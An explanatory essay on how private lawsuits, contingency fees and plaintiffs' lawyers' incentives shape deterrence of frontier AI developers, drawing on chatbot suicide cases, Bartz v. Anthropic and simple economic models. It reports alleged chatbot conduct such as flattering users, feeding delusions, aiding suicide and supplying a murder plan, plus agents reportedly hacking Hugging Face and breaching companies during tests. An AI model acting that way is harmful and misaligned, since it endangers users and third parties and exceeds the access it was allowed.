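# Private Lawsuits and Frontier AI Safety: How Plaintiffs' Lawyers' Incentives Affect Deterrence

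## How lawsuits are supposed to make AI developers careful

In a private lawsuit over artificial intelligence, people or businesses sue a company for money because they believe its AI system injured them. In the United States, most of these claims rest on tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as carelessness or the sale of a defective product. Courts began hearing the first sizeable group of these cases in 2025. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in a federal court in Florida, and *Raine v. OpenAI*, which a family filed in San Francisco in August 2025, each followed the suicide of a teenager who had been using a chatbot. In January 2026, the chatbot company Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle the Garcia case and four others like it.

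A suit like this may get a family some money. It may also affect companies that nobody has sued yet, because a developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. Economists call this effect deterrence, and it is why people who worry about the risks of AI are interested in tort law.

The defendants of most concern here are frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A 2025 California statute, SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue, together with its affiliates, above $500 million in the previous year. These thresholds determine who must publish safety plans and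 report incidents, but anyone can be sued in tort, whether or not they meet them.

### What an injured person has to prove

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists three purposes of tort law: to compensate injured people, to deter harmful conduct and to punish it. Compensation is the main purpose in most cases. A defendant who carelessly does $3,000 of damage to someone's property may owe the owner $3,000, and a person with a bodily injury can also recover for pain and suffering. For especially bad conduct, courts can add punitive damages on top of compensation, though the Constitution and statutes can limit them.

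The most common tort is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A plaintiff (the person suing) must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury the law recognises. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example of how this might apply to a frontier developer. Researchers at an AI company are testing what a new model can do and prompt it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes the test environment through a hole in the company's containment and damages millions of machines around the world. The machines' owners would argue that the company owed a duty of care to everyone it foreseeably put at risk, and that a reasonable company would have closed the hole.

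Under strict liability, defendants must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the standard examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Products liability, the law on defective goods, is also partly strict, because the buyer of a defective product does not have to prove that the seller was careless.

It is not settled which of these rules covers AI models. According to Ramakrishnan's 2026 law review article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. No state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service, and courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. But negligence law gives only narrow protection against purely financial loss or emotional injury, so someone defrauded by a badly built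 AI sales agent might have no claim against the developer, even if the developer was careless.

### How a case proceeds, and who pays for it

A suit begins when the plaintiff files a complaint. If the judge does not dismiss it, the case moves to discovery, where each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions. An AI company may have to turn over internal test results or messages in which engineers discussed a danger before release. According to the U.S. Courts website, the overwhelming majority of civil cases end before trial, through a judge's order or a settlement.

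When one product hurts many people, courts can handle their claims together as a class action or a mass tort. In a class action, a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with the same claim, and the result binds the whole group. In a mass tort, people bring individual injury suits over the same product or conduct, and each suit remains a separate case even though courts handle them together. A class action needs only a handful of named plaintiffs, but in a mass tort every claimant needs a lawyer, and someone has to find those claimants. One defence lawyer told the ABA Journal for *High-risk, high-reward world of mass torts is a billion-dollar business* that firms can spend tens of millions of dollars on television and social media advertising with no guarantee of recovering any of it.

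Few injured people could pay for a lawsuit themselves, so their lawyers usually work for a contingency fee, which is a share of whatever the case brings in. If the share is a third, a lawyer who wins $300,000 keeps $100,000, while one who loses earns nothing and has often paid for the experts as well. This arrangement lets people without savings sue, but it also means that lawyers have to decide which injuries are likely to bring in enough to justify the time and money they put into a case.

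### The economic argument

The person who causes an accident may not bear the harm to its victims. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) sets out the standard economic model, in which x is what a company spends on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident given that spending, and h is the harm if one happens. The total cost to society is x + p(x)h. A company that never pays for accidents considers only x, so it spends too little on care. Under strict liability, it also bears the expected harm, p(x)h, so the level of care that minimizes its own total cost also minimizes society's.

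Negligence leads to the same result in a different way. If courts set the standard of reasonable care at that best level, a company will meet it to avoid all liability, but will not exceed it, because more care would cost money and save nothing. The idea predates the algebra and appears in a 1947 opinion, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, in which Judge Learned Hand weighed the burden of a precaution against the probability of an injury multiplied by its size. The Berkman Klein Center's *Legal Theory* guide uses the opinion to illustrate the economic definition of negligence.

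For a single precaution the argument comes down to a comparison. Let c be the cost of the precaution, Δp the amount by which it lowers the probability of harm, and H the harm. The precaution is worth taking, from society's point of view, whenever c is less than Δp × H. But a company compares c with what it expects to save, and it saves only on harm it would have had to pay for. Call the fraction it expects to pay r, the share of harm paid. The company takes the precaution if

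c < r × Δp × H

To put invented numbers on the escaped worm example, suppose an escape would do $100 million of damage and has a 2% chance of happening in a given year. Better containment would cut that chance to 1% and cost $600,000 a year. It would prevent an expected $1 million of harm a year (1% of $100 million), so a developer that paid for all the harm would buy it and come out $400,000 ahead. Now suppose that the victims all lose about the same amount, that half of them sue, and that those who sue settle for 40% of their loss. Then r is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. Containment now saves the developer only $200,000 a year, less than the $600,000 it costs, so even a developer that is neither reckless nor ill-informed would not buy it.

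That calculation fits strict liability best. Under negligence, a developer with good containment owes nothing for the escapes that still occur, so poor containment could expose it to liability for the whole 2% risk, not just the avoidable part. At r = 0.2 that is an expected $400,000 a year, still less than the $600,000 that good containment costs. This figure is probably too high, because plaintiffs normally have to show that the injury would not have happened but for the carelessness, and half of these escapes would have happened anyway. If courts could tell which half, the figure would drop back to $200,000. The precaution therefore starts to pay for itself at an r between 0.3 and 0.6, depending on how well courts can tell which escapes were avoidable.

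The model has other weaknesses. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) points out that negligence gives companies no proper incentive to take precautions a court cannot observe, and does not control how much of a risky activity they undertake. As Weil notes, a driver can be held liable for speeding, but not for choosing to drive a large car that day. For a frontier developer, the equivalent choices are which models to train and how soon to release them, and these may matter more than any particular safeguard.

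Scholars also disagree about whether r should be 1. Ramakrishnan worries that stricter liability would suppress useful models, because developers do not collect all the benefits their models bring to other people and so should perhaps not bear all the costs. Weil would rather subsidize those benefits and have developers bear the costs they cause. This is part of a wider disagreement over the role of tort law. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives it the central role, while van der Merwe and colleagues see it as a supplement to regulation. At an r of 0.2, though, both camps would have reason to worry that developers will skip precautions like the one in the example.

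### What determines the share of harm paid

Between an injury and a payment that the developer feels, four things have to happen:

1. Someone sues.
2. A lawyer invests enough in the case to make it a threat.
3. The case settles, or occasionally reaches a verdict, for some fraction of the loss.
4. Someone pays, and the cost reaches the developer.

In the worm example, the first step accounts for the half and the next two for the 40%. The example assumes the last step, which is optimistic. If an insurer covers half of every settlement and charges careful and careless developers the same premium, r falls from 0.2 to 0.1. An insurer that can observe a developer's precautions and sets its premium accordingly restores the incentive. A developer may also be judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay the damages a court might order. It then leaves any harm beyond its assets out of its calculations.

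Nobody has measured how low r is for AI harms. Evidence from other fields suggests that the first step alone can remove most claims. Fewer than 2% of patients injured by medical negligence file a claim, according to Shepherd (2014), and many of the rest cannot find a lawyer who will take the case. RAND researchers surveyed more than 17,000 American adults about injuries and illnesses of every kind. Only 2.1% of those with a significant injury or illness sued, according to Ellen Bublick's 2025 review of the results for Jotwell.

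Neither figure is an estimate of r. Most illnesses are nobody's fault, and about three quarters of the people in the RAND survey blamed no one. Also, r is a share of harm, not of victims, and the most seriously injured people are the most likely to seek compensation. Among people who blamed someone else for an extremely serious injury, 93% did so. Bublick considers 2% of tens of millions of harms a sizable number. If the few who sue carry much of the total loss, r could be well above 2%. It could even exceed 1 when juries award punitive damages or a company settles weak claims. r also excludes the developer's own legal bills from an accident. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system as a whole spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

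AI adds further obstacles. If a criminal uses a model to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose model it was. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes the market for AI legal services as one where careless companies go largely unpunished, because providers limit their liability by contract and cases cost too much to prove.

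In theory, courts could make up the shortfall by raising damages. If an injurer has to pay for only a fraction q of the accidents it causes, damages of 1/q times the harm raise its expected payment to the full amount of the harm. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) bases its case for punitive awards on this point. In the worm example, the half of the victims who sue would have to receive twice their loss instead of 40% of it. Courts normally base punitive damages on how badly the defendant behaved instead, and a company can escape most of its liability without behaving especially badly.

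So r depends mainly on what happens to the claims, and plaintiffs' lawyers have more influence over that than anyone else. They turn away many would-be plaintiffs (53% of those in the RAND survey, usually because the suit would cost too much or was unlikely to succeed), so in practice they control who sues. They also decide how much to put into each case. Clients formally have the final say on a settlement, but they usually depend on the lawyer to tell them what their case is worth. Only the final step, which determines who pays, is largely outside the lawyers' control.

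Plaintiffs' lawyers have different interests from their clients and the public. Economists use the term agency costs for the losses that arise when someone acting for others follows his or her own interest instead. A lawyer on a one-third fee does all the extra work on a case but keeps only a third of what it adds, which can be a reason to settle early. The public benefits from a suit because it prevents harm, but no one pays the lawyer for that. Shavell gives an extreme case in which a precaution costing a hundredth of the harm would prevent an otherwise certain injury. Suing would cost more than the injury, so no one sues and the injurer doesn't take the precaution.

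These interests do not always lower r. The firm that advertises for clients may bring in thousands of people who would never have sued, and a lawyer with many similar cases can afford experts that no single client could. A higher r would not guarantee more safety, however. At an r of 0.2, the developer in the example expects to pay $400,000 a year. Halving the chance of an escape would save it $200,000, but it could save the same amount by halving r, perhaps through tougher contract terms or fewer written records of known dangers. Such defensive spending lowers what the company pays for harm without making the harm less likely, and it may be much cheaper than better containment. The effect of lawsuits on safety therefore depends on whether each step from injury to payment raises or lowers r, and on what the developer changes in response.

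## Which AI harms lawyers choose to sue over

A lawyer on a contingency fee spends money on a case long before knowing whether it will bring any in, much as an investor does. The expected profit is

fee share × chance of recovery × recovery − cost

and a lawyer who cared only about money would take every case where this came out above zero. The cost includes the lawyer's own time as well as experts and document review. Three invented cases show how differently AI harms fare.

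| Case | Fee share | Chance of recovery | Recovery | Cost | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot user's death | 35% | 50% | $10m | $1m | +$0.75m |
| Small losses for two million users who agreed to arbitration | 25% | 5% | $100m | $3m | −$1.75m |
| A dangerous near miss that injured no one | 35% | 0% | $0 | $0.5m | −$0.5m |

The two million users lost $50 each, for a total of ten times the recovery in the death case, but only the death case is worth taking. To break even, the lawyer would need a 12% chance of recovery on the users' claims, but the actual chance is 5%. The death case needs a 29% chance, and its actual chance is higher. A lawyer can't recover anything for a near miss, because negligence law requires an injury. If a model gave a stranger most of a recipe for a pathogen and the stranger then lost interest, the developer might have been more careless than in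 the other two cases, but nobody would have damages to claim.

A second case of the same kind costs less than the first because lawyers can reuse some of their work. Suppose they spend $600,000 of the $1 million in the death case learning how the developer built and tested its model. The next death case against the same developer then costs $400,000, and is worth bringing if the chance of success is above 11%. So lawyers have a reason to look for more of the injuries they already know how to sue over.

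The chatbot cases fit this pattern. The Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm founded in 2021 to sue over social media's effects on young people, brought the Garcia case with the Tech Justice Law Project in October 2024. In November 2025 the two filed seven suits against OpenAI. In their petition to group the ChatGPT cases, which led to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), they stressed that the cases involved the same product and that OpenAI would probably raise the same defences in all of them. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, notes that many other firms now advertise for AI suicide cases.

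### What sets the chance of recovery

Six legal issues explain much of the difference between a case with a 50% chance of success and one with a 5% chance. A case has to get past every issue that applies to it, so the chances multiply. If a death case faces four of the issues and has an independent 80% chance on each, its overall chance is 41% and it is still worth bringing. If it faces all six, its chance drops to 26%, just below break-even.

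**Product or service.** A plaintiff can use strict products liability only if the AI system is a product. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Florida ruled in the Garcia case that the Character.AI app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) describes precedents on each side. In 2002, a federal court in Connecticut refused to treat the video game *Mortal Kombat* as a product in a suit by a mother who blamed it for the stabbing of her son, because the alleged harm came from the game's expressive content. In 2022, a Florida trial court treated the Lyft app as a product in a suit by someone hit by a Lyft driver.

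Conway's distinction favours complaints about design, such as a missing age check, over complaints about a particular sentence the chatbot wrote. The distinction may be hard to apply, since a language model's design shows up mostly in what it writes. Conway also let claims proceed against Google as an alleged component maker, which matters to a lawyer because Google can pay far more than a start-up can.

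The ruling held only that the claims could proceed if the alleged facts were true. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reported that Conway let most of the tort claims proceed, including wrongful death, but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The January 2026 settlement ended the case without a trial. On 3 February 2026, the San Francisco court grouped 12 ChatGPT cases and paused all challenges to the complaints until a judge took over the group.

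**Causation through someone's own act.** When a chatbot user dies by suicide or kills someone, the developer can argue that the user's own act was the real cause. In its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI pointed to Adam Raine's earlier problems and said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis lines, family and other help more than 100 times. Plaintiffs have several ways to counter this argument. Megan Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if the company had warned her of its dangers, and Judge Conway accepted that as a sufficient claim. Four of the ChatGPT death cases allege that OpenAI broke California's criminal ban on aiding suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Under this theory, called negligence per se, breaking a safety statute can itself establish carelessness, but the plaintiff must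 still prove that the breach caused the death.

When a user kills someone else, the case depends on what the developer could have foreseen. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes OpenAI's motion to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. That argument looks weaker in the suits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that, months before the shooting, OpenAI considered alerting police to the shooter's conversations, decided against it and closed the account, and that the shooter then opened another.

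The First Amendment may be the largest threat to these cases. Calvert argues that it protects chatbot output, and that if courts agree, most tort claims will fail unless the plaintiff can meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence. Judge Conway wrote only that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, and in July 2025 she refused to certify the question for an early appeal. The widow suing over the Florida State shooting is now fighting the same defence in another Florida federal court (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

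A defamation plaintiff has less need to deny that the output is speech, because defamation law has always covered some false statements. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck go ahead with a suit against Google (Claims Journal, 2026). Starbuck alleges that Google's Bard chatbot spread false accusations of sexual assault.

**Section 230** of the 1996 Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from liability for what other people post on them. The Florida State plaintiffs say it does not cover ChatGPT, because ChatGPT writes its own answers instead of storing other people's, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*. One ruling that supports their argument is *Bouck*, in which a court allowed claims against a social media platform on the theory that its generative AI tools could make it a creator of unlawful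 content. But Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the decision came before any findings of fact and does not bind other courts. The law firm Quinn Emanuel thinks AI developers may face more risk from claims about design and duty of care than from the kind that Section 230 traditionally blocks.

Negligence law gives only narrow protection against purely financial loss, which hurts victims of bad tax advice or a failed business tool much more than a bereaved family. Garcia was a death case, so it did not clarify how this rule applies to AI. A lawyer whose client has lost only money will usually want to sue under a contract or a statute.

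**Arbitration clauses and class waivers.** A company's terms of use may require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator individually and to give up class actions. Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to arbitrate a $50 loss, so an enforceable clause can end the two million users' case before a court looks at what happened. Courts do not always enforce these clauses. When ChatGPT users sued Microsoft over its cloud-computing deal with OpenAI, a California federal judge refused to send their claims to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

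People who never used the product have usually not agreed to its terms, so in this respect the victims of a shooting can be better placed to sue than paying customers.

### The suits on file

On 4 September 2026, Dupré counted more than 50 suits against OpenAI in which people blamed ChatGPT for psychological harm, injury or death. That total is a limited guide to the range of AI harms, because most of the suits, 37, came from the Tumbler Ridge attack, which killed eight people and wounded 27. Families filed seven in April, and teachers and students who survived filed another 30 around the start of September.

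The suits over suicide and delusions are fewer but involve many separate incidents. Five of the eight cases in the original petition to group the ChatGPT suits concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In the other three, the users survived and sued for themselves. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen complaints in California before adding four more on 14 October 2026. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law. The plaintiffs typically allege that ChatGPT flattered users, imitated human feeling and kept them talking when it should have sent them to someone who could help. The Garcia case settled without a court deciding whether a chatbot caused a death, and as of February no court had decided that question in the California cases, which were frozen.

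A growing number of lawsuits concern killings. Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the Florida State shooting, sued OpenAI on 10 May 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the gunman choose weapons and a time when the campus would be busy. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* covers a suit alleging that the chatbot fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and gave her a plan to murder him.

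These cases have an advantage over suits for many other AI injuries because the alleged wrong is in writing. Chat logs can show what a user asked and how the chatbot replied. In December 2026 a California judge ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

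At least two suits concern medical advice. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor blames the chatbot for a delay in seeking care that led to a massive pulmonary embolism. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents say it drew up a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure drug that was keeping their daughter alive. Both complaints allege severe physical injuries. Lawyers would find it hard to make money from a suit over bad medical advice that caused only a week of discomfort.

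Lawyers do sometimes sue over injuries spread thinly across many people. On 13 October 2026 a mother and her two children brought a proposed class action over OpenAI's acquisition of children's data. Two ChatGPT users have brought another over outside contractors who read private conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Elon Musk's company xAI faces one over sexualised fake images made with its Grok chatbot. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy* lists eleven legal claims in the complaint, which lawyers representing women filed on 23 January 2026. xAI has asked the court to halt the case and wants to move it to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*.

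A class action over small losses can be worth filing even when the simple formula makes it look unprofitable, because the lawyer doesn't have to commit the full cost at the start. Suppose the lawyer for the two million users spends $500,000 to get a ruling on arbitration, has a 10% chance of winning it, and spends the other $2.5 million only after a win, which brings a 50% chance of recovery. The overall chance of recovery is still 5%, but the expected cost falls from $3 million to $750,000, and the case now has an expected profit of $500,000. An early loss still leaves the users with nothing and costs the developer little, so such a filing may add less to deterrence than it appears to.

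### Bartz v. Anthropic and the price of a book

The biggest payment so far came from a copyright suit. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors accused the company of downloading their books from two pirate libraries. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and a federal judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) describes the settlement as the largest known in a US copyright case, and the suit as one of dozens by copyright owners.

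Copyright law lets the owner of a registered work claim statutory damages, a sum set by law, without proving any loss. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives a range of $200 to $150,000 per work, with $750 the most common award. Anthropic's settlement covered 482,460 works. The company would have owed $362 million at $750 each and about $72 billion at the maximum. It settled for roughly $3,000 per work.

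A rule like this would make the small-loss case worth bringing. If a statute gave each of the two million users $750 instead of the $50 they lost, the possible recovery would be $1.5 billion. Even with a 5% chance of success, a lawyer who risked the full $3 million for a 25% fee could expect to net $15.75 million.

The Bartz lawyers first asked for $300 million, or 20% of the fund, and later reduced the request to $187.5 million. Judge Martínez-Olguín thought a percentage that high would be a windfall and started instead from the lawyers' hours at their normal rates, which came to $27.1 million. She multiplied that by 3.75 for the risk they took and the result they won, and awarded $101.6 million, almost 6.8% of the fund. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) puts this at about $2,953 an hour.

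The lawyers had also spent $2.6 million on expenses, which the judge reimbursed, bringing their total outlay to about $29.7 million. They got back around $3.50 for each dollar, the same return as in the death case, where a winning lawyer turns $1 million into $3.5 million. If they had received the $300 million they first requested, the return would have been about $10 for each dollar. The comparison understates what they earned on the money they had at risk, because about a third of the credited hours were for future work, much of which they would never have had to do if they had lost.

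For lawyers, the main advantage of copyright cases is scale. A lawyer would have to win 29 of the hypothetical death cases to earn the Bartz fee, and would have to prove in each one that the chatbot caused the death. Authors suing over copyright don't need such proof, and Anthropic's terms of use didn't block their claim because it concerned files Anthropic had taken from elsewhere. The court described the claim over the downloading as strong, but a loss at trial or on appeal could still have left the authors with nothing.

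This makes it expensive for a developer to get its training data from the wrong source, but it does much less to make the model safe. Besides the money, the relief Martínez-Olguín described was the destruction of the pirated files, and the authors kept their right to sue over what Claude writes.

### The harms developers worry about most

Frontier developers focus on different dangers in their published safety frameworks, mainly cyberattacks, models that escape human control, and help with biological weapons. They mostly hope to catch near misses. If a test shows that a model could help build a weapon, nobody has a legal claim, and if the weapon were used, the harm could far exceed the developer's assets.

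Lawsuits over cyber incidents are a nearer prospect, because some incidents already have victims. In July 2026, news emerged that OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI repository Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that its own models had breached three companies during security tests. Techdirt discussed both incidents alongside a new ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court held that when an AI agent is used to access a computer, the federal hacking law treats a person, not the agent, as accessing it, but the ruling leaves open which person. A company in Hugging Face's position would at least know whom to blame, but its losses might be mostly financial, and it might not want to sue a firm it does business with.

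Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix report that the complaints cite the Hugging Face incident and the danger of "rogue" agents. Iowa added a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. A private plaintiff may have sued over something similar, but the private cases above are about deaths, delusions, bad advice, privacy, reputation, fake images and copying.

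Some of these suits could still affect the larger risks. Joshi's complaint alleges that OpenAI had no adequate way to pass dangerous conversations to a human reviewer, and the Tumbler Ridge suits concern a user who came back after the company banned them. A developer that fixed those two problems would also make it harder for someone to get help with a biological weapon. The families' lawyers don't need to show that, and doing so would not increase their fee.

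## How a lawyer's interest differs from the client's and the public's

When lawyers work for a share of the recovery, the fee affects which cases they take, how much they spend on each one, and which settlement offers they recommend. Clients rarely know enough to check their lawyer's spending or settlement advice, and in a class action most of them have never met the lawyer.

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, worked out much of the theory in the 1980s. American law relies on "private attorneys general", lawyers who serve the public by suing for people who could not afford to sue alone. Coffee's *Rescuing the Private Attorney General* (1983) tried to explain why paying these lawyers like bounty hunters was not working. His *Rethinking the Class Action* (1987) argued that the lawyer in a class action is an independent entrepreneur, who often prepares the case before finding a client.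 One retired attorney, Harry Lewis, had filed nearly 100 shareholder suits as a plaintiff in Manhattan's federal court since 1971.

Nobody in a large class has much reason to supervise the lawyer. Someone who lost $50 would bear the whole cost of checking the lawyer's work and share the benefit with everyone else. *The Plaintiffs' Attorney's Role in Class Action and Derivative Litigation* (Macey and Miller 1997, first published 1991) concluded that lawyers in this position act largely in their own interest. Company managers also work for a scattered group of owners, but *Cutting Class Action Agency Costs* (Rose 2020) points out that unhappy shareholders can sell their shares. Class members did not choose their lawyer, have no practical way to sell their claims, and usually gain nothing by leaving to sue alone.

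A family suing over a death is better placed to monitor its lawyer, because it hired the lawyer itself and has a lot at stake. Coffee thinks plaintiffs with large stakes make the best monitors. But even an attentive family will struggle to judge whether another $1 million of expert work would be worth the money. In *The Undemocratic Class Action*, Almendares argues that giving clients more control also has a drawback. Clients who suspect that their lawyer's advice is self-serving may ignore it when it is honest, and then decide badly. Almendares would rather have judges scrutinize fees and settlement terms.

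### How much work the lawyer does

A simple model shows how a lawyer's share affects what the defendant pays. Suppose that spending $e million on a case, counting the lawyer's time, brings in $20√e million. The first million spent brings in $20 million, but the hundredth adds only about $1 million. Any further spending costs more than it brings in, so the lawyer and client together do best by spending $100 million to recover $200 million.

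Now suppose that the lawyer pays all the costs and keeps a share s of the recovery. The lawyer's profit is

s × 20√e − e

which is highest at e = 100s². The recovery is then 200s.

| Lawyer's share | Lawyer spends | Defendant pays | Client receives | Lawyer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $6.25m | $50m | $37.5m | $6.25m |
| 50% | $25m | $100m | $50m | $25m |
| 75% | $56.25m | $150m | $37.5m | $56.25m |
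| 100% | $100m | $200m | $0 | $100m |

At a 25% share, the lawyer stops after spending $6.25 million, because spending another $1 million would bring in almost $4 million, of which the lawyer would get less than $1 million. Doubling the share to 50% doubles the defendant's payment and leaves the client better off. Further increases make the defendant pay more but leave the client with less. The fee that is best for the client is therefore lower than the fee that is best for deterrence.

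If the victims' losses came to $250 million, the share of harm paid, r, would be 0.2 with a lawyer who keeps 25% of the recovery and 0.4 with one who keeps 50%. The containment in the worm example cost 60 cents for each dollar of harm it prevented. Under strict liability, a developer would pay for that containment only if it expected r to exceed 0.6, which would require lawyers who keep more than 75%.

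Nobody knows the real curve, and the result depends heavily on who pays the costs. If the client paid 75% of the costs and kept 75% of the recovery, the lawyer would have a reason to spend the full $100 million, but few injured people have that kind of money. A lawyer on 25% would also spend $100 million if they could combine four identical cases and use the same work in all of them.

The model leaves out the defendant's spending. A company facing a $1 million loss could rationally spend almost that much to avoid it, while a lawyer who expects a fee of $200,000 to $300,000 will not spend more than the fee. Coffee calls this imbalance the problem of asymmetric stakes. When Vietnam veterans sued the makers of the herbicide Agent Orange, the defendants spent about $75 million on legal costs, while the veterans' side had trouble raising $1.25 million. Coffee expects the imbalance to matter less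 in very large class actions, where the fee can be big enough to cover any costs the defendant can impose.

Sometimes litigation costs favour the plaintiff instead. If $10,000 of document requests would force a company to spend $100,000 getting a case dismissed, even a baseless suit has settlement value. These settlements raise r but do little for safety, because a company that would have to pay them however careful it was has no reason to be more careful.

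### Settling too soon

Most cases settle, and the lawyer and the client can disagree about when. *Some Agency Problems in Settlement* (Miller, 1987) was an early study of such conflicts. Suppose the defendant offers $3 million to settle. A trial has a 60% chance of bringing in $10 million and would cost the lawyer another $1.2 million. A lawyer on a one-third fee would get $1 million by settling. The expected fee from a trial is $2 million, or $800,000 after costs, so the lawyer prefers to settle. The client would receive $2 million from the settlement but could expect $4 million from a trial.

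Clients can also hold out too long, because they don't pay for the trial. A $5.5 million offer is worth more to the client and lawyer together than the $4.8 million they could expect from a trial after costs. But the client's share of the offer would be $3.67 million, less than the $4 million the client could expect in court. Real clients often can't afford to gamble, though, and a family with medical bills may be right to take a guaranteed $2 million.

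Judges sometimes use the lodestar method instead, which bases the fee on the lawyer's hours, as the judge did in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Coffee argues that this encourages lawyers to run up hours and then settle for a low amount just before trial, when they have done most of the work they will be paid for and could still lose everything. Judges have to approve class settlements, but they also benefit when a long case ends. In a 1985 securities case that Coffee cites, the court assumed that even a poor settlement is nearly always better than a good trial.

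Many judges award a percentage but check it against the lawyer's hours. Gilles and Friedman (2006), in *Exploding the Class Action Agency Costs Myth*, show how this check could lead lawyers to settle for far less than a case is worth. In their example, a company would owe $1 billion if it lost at trial, and the plaintiffs have a 75% chance of winning, so the case is worth $750 million. The lawyers can bill at most $5 million in hours before trial, and the court never awards more than four times that amount, so their fee cannot exceed $20 million. At the usual 25%, they reach that limit with a settlement of $80 million. Allowing some margin for error, they have no financial reason to turn down $100 million.

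In this example, the class that the check is meant to protect receives $80 million, when a plain 25% fee on a full-value settlement would have left it $562.5 million. The class would even get $48 million more if the lawyers padded their bill with $3 million in useless hours, because they would then hold out for $160 million.

Gilles and Friedman had no data showing that real lawyers behave this way, and they doubted that anyone could collect reliable data. The Bartz case does not fit the pattern neatly. If the plaintiffs' lawyers had expected a fee of 25%, capped at the $101.6 million they eventually received, they would have gained nothing by pushing the settlement above about $406 million, yet it came to $1.5 billion. They may have hoped for an uncapped percentage, which they first requested. In Gilles and Friedman's argument, lawyers respond to the fee they expect while negotiating, so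 the fee award could weaken the next case more than it weakened Bartz.

### Selling the claims cheaply

A lawyer who settles early may still get the best settlement available at the time, but Coffee also worried about lawyers who knowingly accept a worse one in return for a bigger fee. Parkinson's *Class Actions as Firms* quotes an example from Coffee's 1983 article, in which a purely selfish lawyer would prefer a $500,000 settlement with a $300,000 fee to a $1 million settlement with a $200,000 fee. The smaller settlement saves the defendant $500,000 and earns the lawyer another $100,000, but leaves the class with $600,000 less.

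Gilles and Friedman reply that defendants have no such fee to offer. When a settlement creates a fund for the whole class, the judge decides how much of it the lawyers get. This is a good answer for deals that a judge reviews, but some class actions end before that review. In *The conservative case for class actions*, a 2020 debate published in Judicature, the defence lawyer John Beisner described companies paying class lawyers six-figure sums before the judge had decided whether to let the case proceed as a class action. The named plaintiff gets a little, the other class members get nothing, and no judge has to approve the deal.

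It is hard to tell how common these deals are. Beisner cites a study by the law firm Mayer Brown, which found that plaintiffs voluntarily dropped 30% of one year's federal class actions within five years. But Mayer Brown defends companies, and some of those plaintiffs may have given up without a deal. Brian Fitzpatrick, a law professor at Vanderbilt who took the other side, said that such deals are individual settlements, not a flaw in class actions. The other class members keep their claims, but if those claims are for $50 each, the company may have paid to end the only suit anyone was likely to bring.

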